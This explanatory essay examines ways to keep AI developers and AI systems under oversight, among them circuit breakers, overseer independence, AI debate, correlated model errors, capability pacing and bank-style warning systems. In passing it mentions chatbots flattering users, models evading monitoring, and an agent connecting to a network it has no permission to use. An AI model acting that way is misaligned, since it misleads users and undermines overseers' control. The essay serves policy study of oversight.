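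More inspections don't always help, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat, in which extra inspections of randomly chosen factories did not significantly reduce average pollution. Inspectors were already using their own judgement to visit the worst polluters, so most of the extra visits went to less serious cases. Villages that know they will be audited face quite different pressures from factories that get a few more visits. AI overseers should probably combine random checks with checks of whatever looks most suspicious.

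Complaints are hard to rely on at AI companies. A user can complain when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but may not notice that it has been flattering them. If an AI system writes faulty code inside the company, it may harm no one outside until the code fails. Employees are then the best source of complaints, which is one reason the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals matters outside the company.

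A legislature can also make an agency announce its plans before acting. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) argues that rules about notice, consultation and evidence stop an agency from presenting Congress with a finished policy that is hard to reverse. It also argues that legislators use procedures to favour the groups whose support they needed to pass the law. The legislature thus gains some control over future decisions without having to predict them.

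Wagner, Barnes and Peters's study of air pollution rules is decent evidence that procedures affect who has influence, although in that case the procedures mostly helped industry.

The current American system for reviewing AI models has few such procedures. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear which models the unpublished review framework covers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework. Affected people can't easily complain that an agency broke rules they have never seen.

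Ordinary procedures would have slowed the government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. That delay could be a serious drawback when the danger is urgent, so it makes sense to settle the procedure in advance and leave only the decision to use it for the emergency.

### Circuit breakers

After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, which stop trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to meet to decide on a halt during the fall. Under the current rules, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent.

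The 7 percent trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic. The index ended those days down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 percent, so it closed below the trigger level on three of them, but its losses never reached 13 percent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the breakers had worked as intended, and found little sign that traders had rushed to sell as the index approached the trigger. But the group's members had helped design the rules they were judging, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

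China's circuit breakers worked much worse. From January 4, 2016, its exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5 percent, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7 percent. The index hit both limits on the first day, and again on January 7 within half an hour of the opening, after only about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the system that evening and said it had done more harm than good.

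With only two percentage points between the limits, investors who wanted to sell had good reason to hurry before the market closed for the day. Economists call this a *magnet effect*. The breakers were probably not the only cause, because the Chinese market was also under other strains, such as worries about the currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But a badly chosen threshold seems to have made the fall worse.

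Setting rules slowly can leave a bad threshold in place for a long time. The American circuit breakers did not trigger during the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices briefly plunged, and the exchanges' lower thresholds took effect almost three years later.

Overseers of AI would also need a number that everyone trusts. Anyone can look up the S&P 500, but METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI that speeds up research, and outsiders couldn't see most of the data involved. An automatic halt would be easier to design for a simpler trigger, such as an AI agent connecting to a network it has no permission to use. The company or regulator could then take its time deciding whether to restart the agent.

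### Pay, tenure and the next job

Long terms and secure budgets protect overseers from people who might punish them for an unwelcome decision. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks*, found that industrial countries with more legal independence for their central banks had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made little difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often. A long term may therefore offer little protection if politicians routinely cut it short. However, high inflation can also get a governor fired, which would explain part of the link between turnover and inflation.

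An oversight body whose members have secure jobs can still lose its funding and staff. In late 2010, Hungary's governing majority took away the fiscal council's funding and staff after the council criticised the new government's plans. Meta's Oversight Board has a similar weakness, because Meta decides how much to pay it after the current funding commitment ends in 2028. A law that funds an AI overseer through a fixed levy on companies would help, as long as no single company or displeased official can stop the payments in any given year.

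The evidence for cooling-off periods, which bar officials from joining the industry for some time after they leave, is weaker because the studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers had opposite results. These periods would also make it harder for an AI overseer to hire. People who can check a leading AI company's claims could usually earn far more by working for one, and fewer of them would join the government if they had to stay out of the industry for two years after leaving.

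### Rival advisers and AI assistants

A steering body can also get advice from competing optimizers. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) extends the theory of biased advice to two experts who speak in turn. The decision-maker gains from hearing both if they are biased in opposite directions, but if they share the same direction of bias, hearing both is no better than hearing the less biased one alone. For the regulator setting a pollution limit, an environmental group that understands the factory would be much more useful than a second factory owner.

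Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this with AI in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People answered questions about a story they hadn't read. Two AI models argued for different answers and could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked. The human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had only the question and the possible answers. Some of that gain comes simply from learning something about the story. Every question also had a correct answer, which isn't true of many questions that committees face.

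The main objection is that rival AI systems may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models came from different developers.

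One AI is a weaker check on another when the two share blind spots. Suppose one AI writes 100 faulty pieces of code, and a second AI reviews them and misses 5 percent of ordinary faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, five faulty pieces get through. If 40 of the faults fall in a shared blind spot, the reviewer misses all 40 plus 5 percent of the other 60, so 43 get through. A third AI with the same blind spot would miss those 40 too.

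The overseer can reduce this problem by choosing an assistant based on the errors it catches in the system under review, rather than its average score. Planting known faults is a good way to measure this. Keeping some human checks that don't start from an AI summary also helps, even if the humans make more mistakes overall, because their mistakes are more likely to differ from the AI's. Competition among AI companies is less useful on questions where they all want the same answer, such as whether the government should be able to stop a release.

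### Slowing the AI companies down

Companies could slow the development of AI instead of helping overseers keep up. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. To preserve human control, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that companies show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company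 that broke the rules.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. *Pretraining loss* is the logarithm of perplexity, so it measures the same thing on a different scale. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is sensible because it ties the optimizer's progress to the overseer's ability to check it.

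Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but listed three problems with using loss as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

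A developer could also make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives no probability to text containing that letter, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but might struggle to spot one that relied on an unusual choice of training data with an innocent explanation.

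Kaplan also worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models to do things people don't want. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites a further point from the same reply: companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and might then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues call this an *overhang*, but still think the proposal would be good if a reasonable third party enforced it.

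Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what an overseer cares about but probably harder to measure, and the dispute over Anthropic's August report was about the last one.

Another approach is to require a waiting period before a new model can help improve future ones. Amodei proposes perhaps 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, and Anthropic says it will try 14 days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate the effects of applying such a delay to every improvement from January 2027. The longer period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day period by about two weeks.

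By contrast, in Lifland's model, a single six-week delay to pretraining, the length Anthropic announced, would have delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. This is consistent with Amodei's view that six weeks is a long time commercially, since a company can keep doing research while it waits to train a model. Lifland's estimates are highly uncertain medians for events that haven't happened, so the comparison between the policies is more useful than the exact dates.

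Another proposal would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that a company could cheat a basic accounting system, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

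Slowing an AI system down may not help its overseers much by itself. If a reviewer has time to check only 1 percent of the system's output, halving the output raises that to 2 percent. A pause is more valuable if overseers use it to build better tests, hire people or work through a backlog. If an adviser is gradually changing what a committee wants, slowing down does little except make the change take longer.

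### Borrowing from bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a system that would tighten controls automatically when AI advances quickly. The system borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Those rules make banks with riskier assets hold more capital, and let regulators demand more during a lending boom.

In the first of the system's two layers, company staff, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous capabilities or security failures to a government clearinghouse, which would send each report to a specialist group that already has a plan for responding. The clearinghouse might also notice that the same trick worked against several companies' systems, which no single company could see.

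The second layer would set safeguards for AI systems that companies use internally. One measure estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

potential damage = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1. A powerful model in a sealed environment has almost no reach, so the formula would rate it as nearly harmless. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach value for models above a certain capability. A second measure counts hours of expert testing, with less weight for hours by testers who have less access or independence. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by testers who could only send the model questions would count as at most 200. A third measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results would lead to more audits, tighter network isolation or slower deployment.

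The requirements would rise when capabilities across the industry advanced quickly and fall when progress slowed. Companies might hurry to finish a model before stricter rules arrived, much as traders did in China. Mehta would limit this by changing the requirements gradually, based on recent trends, and by responding immediately when a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance.

Experience in banking gives some reason to doubt that officials would use such a system in good times. The Bank of England raised its extra buffer before the pandemic, then cut it to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending. The Federal Reserve has been able to raise its buffer since 2016, but left it at zero throughout the expansion that ended in 2020. Mehta would also let officials make the final decision on the general level of requirements, and they would have to explain it publicly.

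Companies would have strong reasons to manipulate the measures, as banks have done. Basel's response includes a floor that stops a bank's own model from putting its risk below 72.5 percent of the standard estimate, and Mehta proposes a similar standard method for AI. The government might also misuse the system to spy on companies or punish them, so Mehta suggests court review, limits on data use, and an expiry date unless legislators renew the law.

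The comparison with banking is limited. Regulators can check a bank's balance sheet against its accounts, but no equivalent check exists for AI capability. AI also changes within weeks or months, while lending booms usually last years. If the safeguards fail, no institution can repair the damage as a central bank can by lending to a troubled bank. The paper contains no experiments, and Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and simulated emergencies.

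The ratings below reflect how directly anyone has tested each safeguard, mostly outside AI.

| Channel | Safeguard | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A bad outcome if the overseer refuses or stays silent | A default that favours the overseer | Good for school budgets; a telling case in drug regulation; untested for AI releases |
| Reports from auditors who depend on the company | Random assignment, central payment and repeat tests | Strong, from a randomised experiment on factories |
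| Biased official forecasts | Fiscal councils and outside forecasts | Moderate, from comparisons between countries |
| A regulator judging its own decisions | Separate accident investigators | Weak; useful cases but no good comparison |
| Too much activity to watch | Complaints by affected people | Mixed; little average effect in Indonesian villages |
| Too much activity to watch | Audits and inspections | Strong for near-certain audits; weak for a few extra random visits |
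| Decisions that are hard to reverse | Notice and consultation before acting | Moderate evidence that procedures shift influence, sometimes toward industry |
| No time to decide in an emergency | Rules that trigger automatically | Mixed; tolerable results in the US, a failure in China |
| Threats to an overseer's job or funding | Secure terms and budgets | Moderate for terms, from correlations; mainly individual cases for budgets |
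| Hopes of a job in the industry | Cooling-off periods | Weak, with a real risk of losing good staff |
| Advice from one side | Opposed advisers and AI assistants | Promising experiments; shared errors are a serious limit |
| Output growing faster than review | Capability limits and waiting periods | Forecasts only |
| Risks building up across several companies | Mehta's two-layer warning system | None yet |
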